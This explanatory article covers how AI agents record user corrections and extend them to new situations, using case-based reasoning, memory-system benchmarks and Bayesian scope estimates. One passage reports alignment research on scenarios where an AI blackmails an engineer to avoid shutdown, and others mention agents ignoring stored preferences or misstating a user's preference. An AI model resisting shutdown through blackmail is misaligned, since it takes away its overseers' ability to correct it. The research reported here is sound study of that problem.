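# Generalizing a user's preferences to new situations by analogy with past corrections

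## What it means to treat a correction as a precedent

An AI agent can learn what a particular user wants by generalizing from past corrections by analogy. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text, chooses and carries out actions such as drafting an email, querying a database or editing a file. A correction is feedback in which the user rejects or changes something the agent did, with or without giving a reason. The agent's software can store each correction as a case, which records the situation, what the agent did and how the user corrected it. The stored cases make up the case base. When a new situation resembles an old one, the agent can retrieve the old case and use it as a precedent, or a ground for deciding the new one, much as a court follows an earlier judgment.

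A correction concerns one thing the agent did on one occasion, and users seldom say in which other situations they want it to apply. Someone who says "put the currency symbol next to the amounts" in a report on one client probably means every client, while someone who says "leave out the appendix" may mean only this report. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) describe storing a correction as trivial and knowing when, how and whether to apply it as the hard problem.

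### How feedback reaches the next session

An LLM's output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its input, the text it receives at that moment. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a correction affects the output only while it is in the input. It stays there for the rest of the conversation, but it won't be in a conversation the next day unless some software adds it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor describe a security analyst who tells an agent to check access policies before network configurations, and to keep requesting pages when a service returns its results in parts. The agent improves over the session, but the next morning it makes the same mistakes and the analyst has to repeat every correction.

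Memory systems close this gap with stored text. Vahdat and Vaezipoor divide the work into four layers. The capture layer identifies the correction in the conversation, store saves it, retrieve finds the saved items relevant to the new task, and inject adds them to the model's input. This changes the text the model receives but not the model itself.

Retrieval has to compare texts that may have few words in common. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the distance between two embeddings measures how related the texts are, and a small distance suggests high relatedness. The software computes embeddings for the stored corrections and the new request, then fetches the corrections closest to the request. "Tell the supplier the order is off" and "cancellation notice to vendor" should have nearby embeddings even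 though they share no words. Embedding distance is one of several possible similarity measures (rules that give a number for how alike two situations are), and it mostly reflects subject matter.

Widely used assistants already save corrections for later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote during conversations, usually only on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, a background process now goes through past chats and synthesizes what to carry forward. OpenAI lists instructions like "don't bring up Stan again", which is a correction in the sense used here, among the preferences it should respect. Claude saves memory as separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It can also search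 old conversations by retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching text and adding it to the model's input. Both products mix corrections with facts about the user's job, projects and plans. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), counts corrections and ratings as explicit signals and contrasts them with implicit ones such as response timing, from which an agent has to infer what the user thought.

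### Case-based reasoning

The idea of solving problems by using past episodes is much older than LLMs. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it in artificial intelligence to Roger Schank's work on memory and to CYRUS, a program Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of a former US Secretary of State. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of another he treated two weeks earlier, and he uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide on the new ones. They note that the patients must share important symptoms, not just hair colour, for example.

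Aamodt and Plaza describe the method as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse the information in them to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, in the world or before a teacher, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

For an assistant that writes emails, the cycle begins when the user asks for an email. The assistant retrieves an earlier case and uses it to draft the email. The user reads the draft and may change it, acting as the teacher in the revise step, and the software retains the result. Aamodt and Plaza also want a system to learn from failures by identifying and remembering the reasons for them. This is difficult with user corrections, which show that something was wrong but often leave out the reason.

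*Memento* (2025) puts the cycle into notation for an LLM agent. In a situation *s*, with a memory *M* of past experiences, the agent first picks a case *c* with probability μ(*c* | *s*, *M*), and the LLM then picks an action *a* with probability p(*a* | *s*, *c*). The LLM stays fixed, and the agent learns by updating μ, the policy for picking cases. Separating the two steps is useful because the agent can pick an irrelevant case or misapply a good one.

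The cycle assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the types of problem an agent meets tend to recur. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, calls these assumptions tenets about the nature of the world. The second is easy to accept for office work, but Leake expects the first to hold only when problems are described in the right way.

Applied to preferences, the assumption is that a user wants the same thing in similar situations. This is less straightforward than in engineering, where physics determines whether the same repair works on two oil wells with similar pressure and rock. Whether two emails are similar depends on what the user cares about, and two users may sort the same emails differently. So an agent must know something about the preference it is trying to learn before it can choose the right description of the situation.

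Descriptions that miss the relevant feature can mislead agents. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) reports an agent that had to audit the statistics in a research paper. Its memory supplied a successful case about the same paper and code, but the task in that case had been to match the paper's data pipeline to the code. The agent followed the shared context, never reconstructed the approval and rejection figures, and scored 0.333. This is a single trace chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives a simpler example. A database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly uses "age > 18", and the agent stores the correction "age >= 18". A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost identical, but applying the correction there would create another boundary error by including people who are exactly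 18.

### Maya's emails

The examples from here on involve Maya, an invented user whose assistant writes her emails in one of two styles, brief or full. A factor is a feature of a situation that counts for or against one of the possible actions. Four factors matter here. An internal recipient and a routine matter favour a brief email, while a long-standing relationship and bad news favour a full one.

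Maya has corrected the assistant twice. In correction A, the assistant had sent a long-standing colleague a routine update that was too long, and Maya told it, "this is routine, keep it short". In correction B, it had written too little when telling a new customer that a routine order was cancelled, and she told it, "don't be curt with bad news". The assistant now has three new emails to write. Email 1 is a routine confirmation to a long-standing supplier. Email 2 tells the same supplier that a routine order is cancelled. Email 3 tells a long-standing colleague that a routine meeting is cancelled, which is bad news for them.

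| Email | Favours brief | Favours full | What Maya wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction A | internal recipient, routine matter | long-standing relationship | brief |
| Correction B | routine matter | bad news | full |
| Email 1 | routine matter | long-standing relationship | unknown |
| Email 2 | routine matter | long-standing relationship, bad news | unknown |
| Email 3 | internal recipient, routine matter | long-standing relationship, bad news | unknown |

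Correction A fits many rules, even though it sounds like only one. Some of them have the form "write a brief email whenever…", with conditions drawn from the four factors. For each factor, such a rule can either require the state it had in correction A (internal recipient, routine matter, long-standing relationship, no bad news) or ignore it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. They range from "always be brief" to "be brief with long-standing colleagues on routine matters without bad news", and all of them would have produced the email Maya wanted.

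Correction B eliminates two of the 16 rules, "always be brief" and "be brief whenever the matter is routine". The second is the rule that Maya's words in correction A express most directly, so an assistant that took her stated reason at face value would have learned something false. The remaining 14 rules fit everything she has told it. For each of the three waiting emails, some of those rules call for a brief version and others don't apply. Common sense would rule out a few, since it is odd to make a long-standing relationship a condition of brevity when that factor favours a full email. But a real email has many more than four features, and 20 features would produce more than a million possible rules.

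### Cases, rules and retraining

Methods differ in when they choose among these rules. An agent that consults stored cases keeps corrections A and B as they are and decides how far they apply only when email 1 arrives. An agent that distils its cases into rules chooses early, writing down, say, "be brief with colleagues on routine matters", and then applies that rule without going back to the original case. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) argues for distilling, because an agent should keep the knowledge it gained from a case and not merely the old answer. Retraining the model builds the choice into its weights, where the user can neither read it nor easily undo it. Retraining also suits single users badly. Vahdat and Vaezipoor object that the standard method of training on human feedback adjusts the weights for a whole population, and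 that continual retraining is costly and risks erasing what the model had already learned.

The arguments for cases and rules are more evenly matched. Leake points out that rules take a lot of work to write and may be imperfect in poorly understood domains, whereas a case records what actually happened and can be shown to a user who has doubts. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *Case Repositories* that collections of judged cases complement high-level principles for AI behaviour. The cases are stored outside the model, so the same collection can be used with a different model later.

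Vahdat and Vaezipoor's experiment is the most favourable to rules. They corrected agents on work about one company and tested them on another, in 71 scenarios. Agents without memory complied with 10% of what the corrections required. Compliance rose to 55% when raw passages of old conversations were retrieved into the input, and to 95% when the corrections were compiled into short imperative rules. The gap between those two systems overstates the case for rules, because the 95% system also stored its material differently and delivered each rule at the step where it mattered, and these changes were not tested separately. The 55% system also cut conversations into fragments and mixed corrections with unrelated talk, so it is a poor stand-in for a well-organised collection of past cases. The same team built the systems and the test.

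### Two ways to get it wrong

Whichever method an agent uses, it can over-apply a past correction by following it outside its scope, or under-apply it by failing to follow it within its scope. If Maya wants a full version of email 3 but the assistant cites correction A and keeps it short, it has over-applied A. If she wants email 1 brief but the assistant writes three paragraphs because the supplier is not a colleague, it has under-applied A.

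Over-application can leave the user worse off than an agent with no memory at all, which is called negative transfer. One of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's scenarios tests for this, and the agent without memory passed it every time. Of the five memory systems they built, the one with raw retrieval scored 40%, three more elaborate ones scored 0%, and only the strongest matched the agent without memory. Two existing systems designed to remember facts also passed, but they hardly changed what the agent did. Over all 71 scenarios they scored 12% and 15%, against 10% without memory. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how the same error can affect a user, with a stored preference instead of a correction. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter, with just enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and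 go to another shop later.

Under-application is less noticeable because the user just sees an old mistake again. It can persist even when the correction is in the model's input. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) took corrections from real sessions with coding agents and tested six models on 29 checks of whether later work respected them. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no rules in the input and 55.0% with the complete list. Sometimes a model repeated the rule in its plan and then broke it.

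The errors can also begin earlier, when the software decides what to save. *MindMemOS (2026)*, a memory layer for agents, does not keep corrections in long-term storage if they concern only the current task. This filter can discard corrections the user meant to last if it is too strict, or save passing remarks as lasting instructions if it is too loose.

An assistant can avoid over-applying past corrections by ignoring them all, or avoid under-applying them by following them all everywhere. Lu and colleagues therefore score a model by how often it applies preferences where they fit, minus how often it applies them where they do not, so either strategy would score zero.

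## Recording a correction

When Maya tells her assistant "this is routine, keep it short", the software has to decide whether to save the remark for future emails and, if so, in what form. When the next email arrives, it can retrieve only the remarks it saved, with only the details it recorded.

### Whether to keep it

Maya didn't say how broadly her correction applies. She could mean this update, all updates to this colleague, or routine emails in general. TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built to turn corrections into rules for coding agents, uses the user's wording to determine scope. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary constraint, so TellOnce doesn't save it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. If someone who normally wants concise answers asks for detail "this time",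 the stored preference doesn't change. When the wording leaves the behaviour or its scope unclear, TellOnce creates no active rule.

To make this decision, the software first has an LLM read the user's message alone and flag anything that might be a correction, erring toward false alarms rather than misses. If the LLM flags something, the software reads the recent conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to. It then drafts an interpretation of what the user rejected, what they still accept, and what lasting behaviour this may imply, with exact quotations from the user. Finally, it compares the draft with the user's original words and the existing rules before changing anything in the store.

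The quotations guard against storing an assistant's suggestion as the user's preference. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user didn't answer and instead asked when their passport would expire. LangMem, the memory software in that experiment, still stored the suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed this record without asking, and one told the user that the choice was "per your preference". Better retrieval would not have helped, because the false record looked just like a true one.

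Zhou and colleagues tested their procedure on 192 instructions, made by phrasing 24 recurring behaviours in eight ways each. The phrasing determined the correct response: 120 instructions called for a lasting rule, 48 concerned only the current task, and 24 expressed a lasting wish without making clear when it should take effect. The software rejected all 48 temporary instructions, held back all 24 unclear ones and admitted 113 of the 120 lasting ones. Two independent judges agreed that the saved behaviour, scope and condition matched the instruction for only 105 of the 120. Results also varied by model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 holding back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions. These scores are good, but the test instructions contained clues about duration that "this is routine, keep it short" lacks.

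Saving too much can also cause mistakes. DC-Bench, the benchmark from Vahdat and Vaezipoor's experiment, includes a scenario labeled "no_persist", apparently about a correction that should not last. The agent without memory scored 100% on it, while two of the five memory designs scored 60%.

A correction can also take several messages. Maya might say "shorter", look at the result, and then say "no, put the date back". If the assistant saved the first message separately, it would learn to drop dates. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's software therefore labels each message after a draft as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. It looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses an LLM when these words aren't enough to decide. It then groups one person's corrections until that person accepts the result, because only the final state matters.

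### Four ways to write it down

Suppose Maya also shortened the update herself, from three paragraphs to two sentences. The software could then store correction A in any of four forms.

| Form | What the store holds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw exchange | The request, the long draft, Maya's remark and the short version, word for word | No words, but nothing states what to do next time, so the model must work that out again for every email |
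| Edit | The three-paragraph draft beside the two-sentence version | Her remark that the matter was routine, and any sign of whether she disliked the length or the content she cut |
| Inferred description | "Maya prefers short, direct emails" | The colleague, the routine matter and the absence of bad news |
| Rule with conditions and exceptions | "On routine matters with colleagues, write a brief email. Exceptions: none so far" | Whatever the rule's writer thought irrelevant, such as the long-standing relationship |

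The description is the riskiest form for Maya because it amounts to "always be brief", which contradicts correction B. The rule is consistent with correction B, but it would make email 3 brief even though that email contains bad news.

In a coding example from Zhou and colleagues, a user complains that the agent left debug files behind again and tells it to clean them up before stopping. Mem0, a system that extracts short memories from conversations, turns this order into a fact about the user, that they prefer such files to be gone before a task ends. TellOnce's version adds when the requirement applies (whenever the task may create files) and how to check whether the agent met it (inspect the final workspace for temporary or debug files).

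A conditional rule should also record whom it concerns. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memory distorts agents' answers, describes one recurring failure in which the agent takes a memory that holds for the user and applies it to other people or to a shared decision. An agent may still ignore the limit after it is written down. In another case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, the user accepted a suggestion with an explicit restriction. An agent running on DeepSeek mentioned the restriction but still applied the suggestion to someone new.

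Software can store a correction in more than one form. TellOnce keeps the user's supporting feedback with each rule, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor's strongest system links each rule to a point in the recorded session. These records help when a rule turns out to be wrong. Suppose the assistant stored correction A as "be brief whenever the matter is routine", and correction B contradicts that rule, so it needs narrowing. The original exchange would show that the recipient in correction A was a colleague and that the email contained no bad news. Either fact could supply the missing condition, which the software would have to guess if it had kept only the rule.

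### Inferring a preference from an edit

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for LLM agents that stored inferred descriptions of a user's preferences. It started from the observation that people who use a writing assistant often just fix the draft. In round *t*, the user presents a context *x*ₜ, such as notes for an email. The assistant writes a draft *y*ₜ and the user edits it into *y*′ₜ. The size of the edit is *c*ₜ = Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*′ₜ), the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The assistant should keep the sum of *c*ₜ over all rounds as low as possible.

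Their algorithm, CIPHER, does the following in each round:

1. It computes an embedding of *x*ₜ and finds the *k* stored contexts with the closest embeddings.
2. Each stored context comes with a description of what the user wanted there. If *k* is greater than 1, an LLM merges the *k* descriptions into one, *f*ₜ.
3. The assistant writes the draft from *x*ₜ and *f*ₜ, and the user edits it.
4. If *c*ₜ is at most a small tolerance δ, CIPHER keeps *f*ₜ as the description for this context. If *c*ₜ is larger, an LLM infers a new description that would explain the edits.
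5. CIPHER stores the description together with the embedding of *x*ₜ.

Step 4 treats a nearly untouched draft as approval. Step 5 discards the text of the context to save space, so nobody can later read what the original email was about.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, whose hidden preference depended on the type of document. For example, emails to friends had to be short and informal, while reports to superiors needed structure and a professional greeting. The assistant was not told the document type. The table shows how much the user edited the drafts in total. All retrieval methods used the same embedding model and five stored examples.

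| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all contexts, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| The five nearest raw edits | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The five nearest descriptions, merged (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER's best version for summaries reduced editing by 31%, and its best version for emails, which used a different embedding model, reduced it by 73%. Giving the assistant the raw edits helped with summaries but not with emails, where it had to work out what the edits had in common from long pairs of texts. Using a single description for all contexts made summaries worse than learning nothing, an early example of negative transfer.

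The experiment suited the method because the preference depended only on the type of document, so similar documents called for the same style. Maya's preferences depend on details, such as whether an order is going ahead, that may hardly change an embedding. Even in the experiment, preferences from one context appeared in another. The simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a tweet with emojis for paper abstracts, yet CIPHER's descriptions for abstracts mentioned bullet points in rounds 20, 111 and 193. Step 4 may have contributed, since a wrong element stays in the record as long as the user makes few edits.

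A small check with three people gave similar results. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference. But they were editing to a preference the researchers had given them, so the check is weak evidence of how well CIPHER would learn their own preferences.

### Having a correction and following it

CIPHER puts its description into the model's input and relies on the model to follow it. Zhou and colleagues measured how often that works, using two months of one person's sessions with coding agents. From 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each, they extracted 142 records, each pairing a correction with behaviour that violated it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, removed the preference from each task's instructions, and wrote the 29 checks mentioned earlier. They drew the memories and rules from the other 123 records,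 then tested six models on the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checking | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made almost no difference, so distraction by irrelevant rules didn't explain the models' failures. Zhou and colleagues call the shortfall an access–compliance gap, meaning the agent has the correction available but doesn't follow it. In some cases the agent recognized the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

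The last condition covered the same preferences as the 54.0% condition, but it stated explicitly when each rule applied and had a checker compare the agent's behaviour with set criteria. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The absolute figures also reflect one person's habits, and other people's corrections may be easier or harder to follow.

Commercial tools have the same gap. Claude Code, a coding agent, writes notes for itself based on the user's corrections and loads them at the start of each conversation. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these notes as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user has to use a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can block it.

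TellOnce tries to get some of that firmness from ordinary corrections. It tries to compile each rule into a procedure that tests whether the agent complied. A simple rule that applies everywhere, such as a word limit, can be checked with ordinary code. A rule that takes judgment gets a written specification for an LLM to apply. If the rule is clear but the software can't produce a reliable check, the agent sees the rule only as guidance. If the rule's meaning remains ambiguous, it stays inactive and the agent never sees it.

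In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent, in one project, to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. Under the specification, the check applies when the agent edits such a comment, and it needs the text from before and after the edit. Suppose the old comment said to retry once because a legacy proxy closes idle connections. A reworded comment passes if it keeps that explanation, but fails if it keeps the retry and drops the explanation. The check doesn't apply in other projects, and if the earlier text is missing, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

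The software tests each check before using it. The compiler writes three to nine test cases, including some that comply with the rule, some that violate it and at least one where the rule doesn't apply. A separate LLM call labels the cases without seeing the compiler's answers, and then the check runs on every case. If there is any disagreement, the proposal goes back for revision, for up to three rounds. In a trial with 31 rules, the compiler refused to write checks for all 19 rules that the software could not have judged reliably from what it could observe. Of the remaining 12, eight got a check that passed every test case.

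A word limit would be the easiest way to check Maya's "keep it short", but TellOnce isn't allowed to replace a requirement with a simpler one just because it's easier to verify. Her preference also depends on the recipient and the news, and the code-based checks handle only rules without conditions. So an LLM would have to judge whether an email is too long for its purpose, or too curt for a cancelled order, and it can get this wrong. In a test on 48 pieces of work, TellOnce's LLM-based checker made three mistakes, two false alarms and one missed violation.

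Checks can run before the agent takes an action, after it produces a file, and before it replies. A failed check can block the action or prompt a revision, up to three times per user request. The user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules.

In a larger experiment, simulated users with fixed preferences corrected agents on one set of tasks. The researchers then froze the memories and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows results from ClawArena, a benchmark of multi-step work in a changing workspace. Each figure is the share of 474 test questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference.

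| Model | No memory | Mem0 | All rules as text | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

The third and fourth columns of figures separate effects that the first experiment had mixed. Presenting all learned rules as plain text beat Mem0's memories by a wide margin for the two GPT models. Selecting the relevant rules helped a little, and checking with revision cut violations by roughly another 15 percentage points. On a second benchmark, about planning group travel, presenting the rules as text accounted for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Luna's violations fell from 56.5% without memory to 16.8% with all the rules as text and 13.6% with the full system. Checking therefore seems to help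 mainly where a model loses track of a rule during the task.

Task performance stayed about the same. But the violation rate counts only breaches of preferences that apply, so an agent that followed a rule where it didn't belong would generally not lose points. The results are therefore much better evidence about under-application than about over-application. The simulated users are another weakness. When Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with real corrections from five researchers, the simulator was good at predicting when a person would object, but its feedback recovered the preference behind the objection only about two thirds of the time.

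### Where raw conversation falls short

TellOnce's results favour rules over extracted memories. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's earlier comparison, which produced the scores of 55% and 95%, tests rules against the raw exchange. DC-Bench covers a financial-analyst agent and a customer-support agent. Simulated tools return the same results to every system, and GPT-4 scores the output against three to eight requirements.

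The strongest system, forge_dc, has an LLM turn each finished series of corrections into a record with several fields. One field holds the rule as a command. Another marks whether the rule concerns format or content, because formatting rules are harder to find by similarity. A third holds the trigger, which is the point in the old session where having the rule would have prevented the mistake. For correction A, that would be just before the assistant started writing, when it already had the recipient and the subject. forge_dc puts rules that always apply in the input at the start and adds the others when the agent reaches a point that resembles their trigger. On average, it adds 159 tokens per query, compared with 1,705 for raw retrieval.

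In the nine scenarios that test plain recall of a correction, raw retrieval scored 89% and forge_dc scored 100%. In the ten that test persistence, where the correction may come early in a long conversation or be one of a hundred, raw retrieval scored 21% and forge_dc again scored 100%. So the models could usually act on a raw correction in the simple cases, and much of the gap came from cases with a lot of other text to search through.

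The form of the text seems to matter too. One intermediate system added to the input both rules that an LLM had written after studying failed tool calls and the users' corrections in their original words. The agent followed the rules reliably but often ignored the corrections. In another test, the researchers kept the whole original conversation in the input, so that nothing depended on retrieval. Compliance was 69%, and adding forge_dc's rules raised it to 90%.

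Part of that last difference is unrelated to user corrections. Ten of the 71 scenarios test whether the agent can learn from its own tool failures, and raw conversation did very badly on them. Without these ten, rules would still have a large advantage in the main comparison, at about 96% against 62%.

DC-Bench provides less evidence about where a correction should stop applying. In the negative-transfer scenario described earlier, four of the five memory designs did worse than no memory. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that a memory should return nothing by default when nothing needs to change. Their strongest system never failed a scenario that the agent without memory had passed, while each of its four predecessors failed at least one such scenario. That is encouraging, but the agent without memory passed only a handful of scenarios, so memory had few chances to do harm.

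Only three scenarios come under the heading "Generalization Boundary". One appears, from its label, to test whether the agent avoids applying a correction to another company. Every system passed it, including the agent without memory, so it can't show which way of recording a correction best preserves the correction's limits. Because one team built both the systems and the test, the 95% may partly reflect a shared idea of what a correction is. The result held on five other models, where forge_dc scored between 93% and 97%.

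### Whether to store the reason

The software could attach the reason Maya gave in correction A to the rule, as in "write a brief email, because the matter is routine". Vahdat and Vaezipoor tried something similar by adding a one-sentence justification to each of forge_dc's rules. Compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tested. When a model had the reason, it sometimes evaluated the rule and overrode it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor recommend giving the command alone.

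Research on training suggests the opposite. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in these responses, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

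A dataset of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice did even better for its size, though it looked nothing like the test. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, Kutasov and colleagues matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the explanations was essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, about 19 times the rate with that step.

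These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the better responses may have differed in other ways. Two other studies also limit how far the result extends. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of seven rules for assigning trading ships, and then on worked examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so they helped with new cases, but not reliably.

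*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) compared the same five rules with and without reasons. One version gave no reason, another said that the rules bound the model because its constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four rules from a rule to favour America. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, the models behaved much alike whichever version they had been given. But this tested whether models keep following the rules under pressure, not whether reasons help them extend the rules to new situations. Favouring America is also a strange reason for being honest, so a more natural one might have worked better.

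The findings of Vahdat and Vaezipoor and of Kutasov and colleagues can both be true. In training, thousands of explained examples change the model's weights, and the model later acts without any particular explanation in its input. A retrieved reason is a single sentence in the input, next to a rule and a task that may conflict. The model can treat that sentence as grounds to reconsider the rule.

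The two experiments also test different behaviour. DC-Bench mostly checks whether the agent did what a correction required in a situation where it applied, so reconsidering the correction can lower a model's score more than raise it. Kutasov and colleagues wanted good behaviour in situations that the training examples didn't cover. Email 3 is closer to the second kind of problem. Suppose the stored rule says to be brief with colleagues on routine matters, and the record adds that Maya wants this because nobody needs details about a routine update. A model with that explanation might infer that a colleague whose meeting is cancelled does want to know why. DC-Bench has too few scenarios of this kind to show whether reasons would help.

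Developers also put reasons into prompts, so the difference between training and retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving the context or motivation behind an instruction because this can help Claude understand the user's goals. This is general advice for people writing prompts, who know their own reasons and can choose the ones that matter. A justification that software attaches to a stored rule may be vague, incomplete or wrong.

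Even a user's own reason can mislead, as "this is routine" would have done with the cancelled order in correction B. To reduce this risk, a system could save her exact words with the case, give the model only the short rule in clear cases, and add the reason when it is unclear whether the rule applies. TellOnce already keeps the user's feedback with each rule, as this would require. Neither Vahdat and Vaezipoor nor Kutasov and colleagues tested this approach.

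## Estimating how far a correction reaches

Some users state the scope of a correction, as in "for this refactor only". Maya didn't, so her assistant has to estimate how far "keep it short" reaches. It can do this using probability theory, but the answer will depend on how the correction came about, which isn't contained in the correction itself.

### Weighing possible scopes

Psychologists developed the method to explain how people and animals extend what they learn about one thing to other things. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarizes a theory that Roger Shepard published in 1987. Someone who learns that one mushroom is edible assumes that it belongs to a "consequential" region, here a set of edible mushrooms, but doesn't know where that region lies or how large it is. The more a second mushroom differs from the first, the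 fewer of the possible regions contain both, so the person is less confident that the second is edible. The theory predicts that confidence drops roughly exponentially as the difference grows, which is also what experiments find.

A correction poses the same problem, with the scope as the unknown region. Let *x* be the situation in which the user gave the correction, *y* a new situation and *h* one possible scope. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each scope after the correction:

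P(*h* | *x*) = P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*x* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

Here P(*h*) is the probability of scope *h* before the correction, and P(*x* | *h*), the likelihood, is the probability that the correction would have come up in situation *x* if *h* were the true scope. The sum runs over all the scopes considered. To find the probability that the correction applies to *y*, the assistant adds up P(*h* | *x*) for every scope *h* that contains *y*.

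Suppose correction A is the only one so far, and the assistant thinks it could apply to all of Maya's emails, only her routine ones, or only her routine ones to colleagues. Out of every 100 emails she sends, 40 are routine, and 10 of those go to colleagues. The assistant first treats the three scopes as equally likely. It also assumes that the correction was equally likely to come from any email in the true scope, so the likelihood under each scope is 1 divided by the number of emails in that scope, out of the 100.

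| Possible scope | Emails in it | Likelihood | After one correction | After three | Covers email 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 100 | 0.01 | 7.4% | 0.1% | yes |
| Routine emails | 40 | 0.025 | 18.5% | 1.5% | yes |
| Routine emails to colleagues | 10 | 0.1 | 74.1% | 98.4% | no |

The probability that correction A covers email 1, the routine confirmation to a supplier, is 7.4% + 18.5% = 25.9%. After three such corrections, all on routine emails to colleagues, that probability falls to 1.6%.

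This effect is called the size principle. Among the scopes that fit the evidence, smaller ones become more probable, and their advantage grows with each further example. If Maya wanted all her emails short, it would be an odd coincidence for all three corrections to involve routine emails to colleagues, which make up a tenth of her emails.

### How the correction came about

The calculation assumes that the scope influences where corrections appear. Suppose instead that Maya corrects any fault she notices, and she noticed this one because the assistant had just written to a colleague. She would have seen that email whatever scope she had in mind, and all three scopes contain it, so the likelihoods are equal and each scope keeps its probability of one third. The probability that the correction covers Email 1 is then two thirds, and two more corrections of the same kind would not change it.

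*Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee) distinguishes strong sampling, in which examples come from within the true set, from weak sampling, in which they need not. For Maya's three corrections, strong sampling gives 1.6% and weak sampling 66.7%, a difference large enough to determine how the assistant writes email 1.

The assistant's history can show which assumption is closer to the truth. If the assistant has also written long routine emails to suppliers, and Maya read them but objected only to the ones for colleagues, her corrections suggest a narrow scope. If it has only ever written to colleagues, it could not have received a correction about a supplier, so the lack of one is not evidence for either assumption.

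People are sensitive to this difference. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 225 people to imagine exploring a planet for rocks that contain a substance called plaxium. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all with plaxium. One group learned that the rocks were collected by a robot whose claw could pick up only small ones. The other learned that these were the first rocks to test positive on a plaxium-sensitive camera. After two rocks, there was no clear difference between the groups. After six and after twelve, the camera group was less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium, presumably because the camera should have found some by then. Similarly, if an assistant has written only to colleagues, the lack of corrections for other readers is not evidence that a preference applies only to colleagues.

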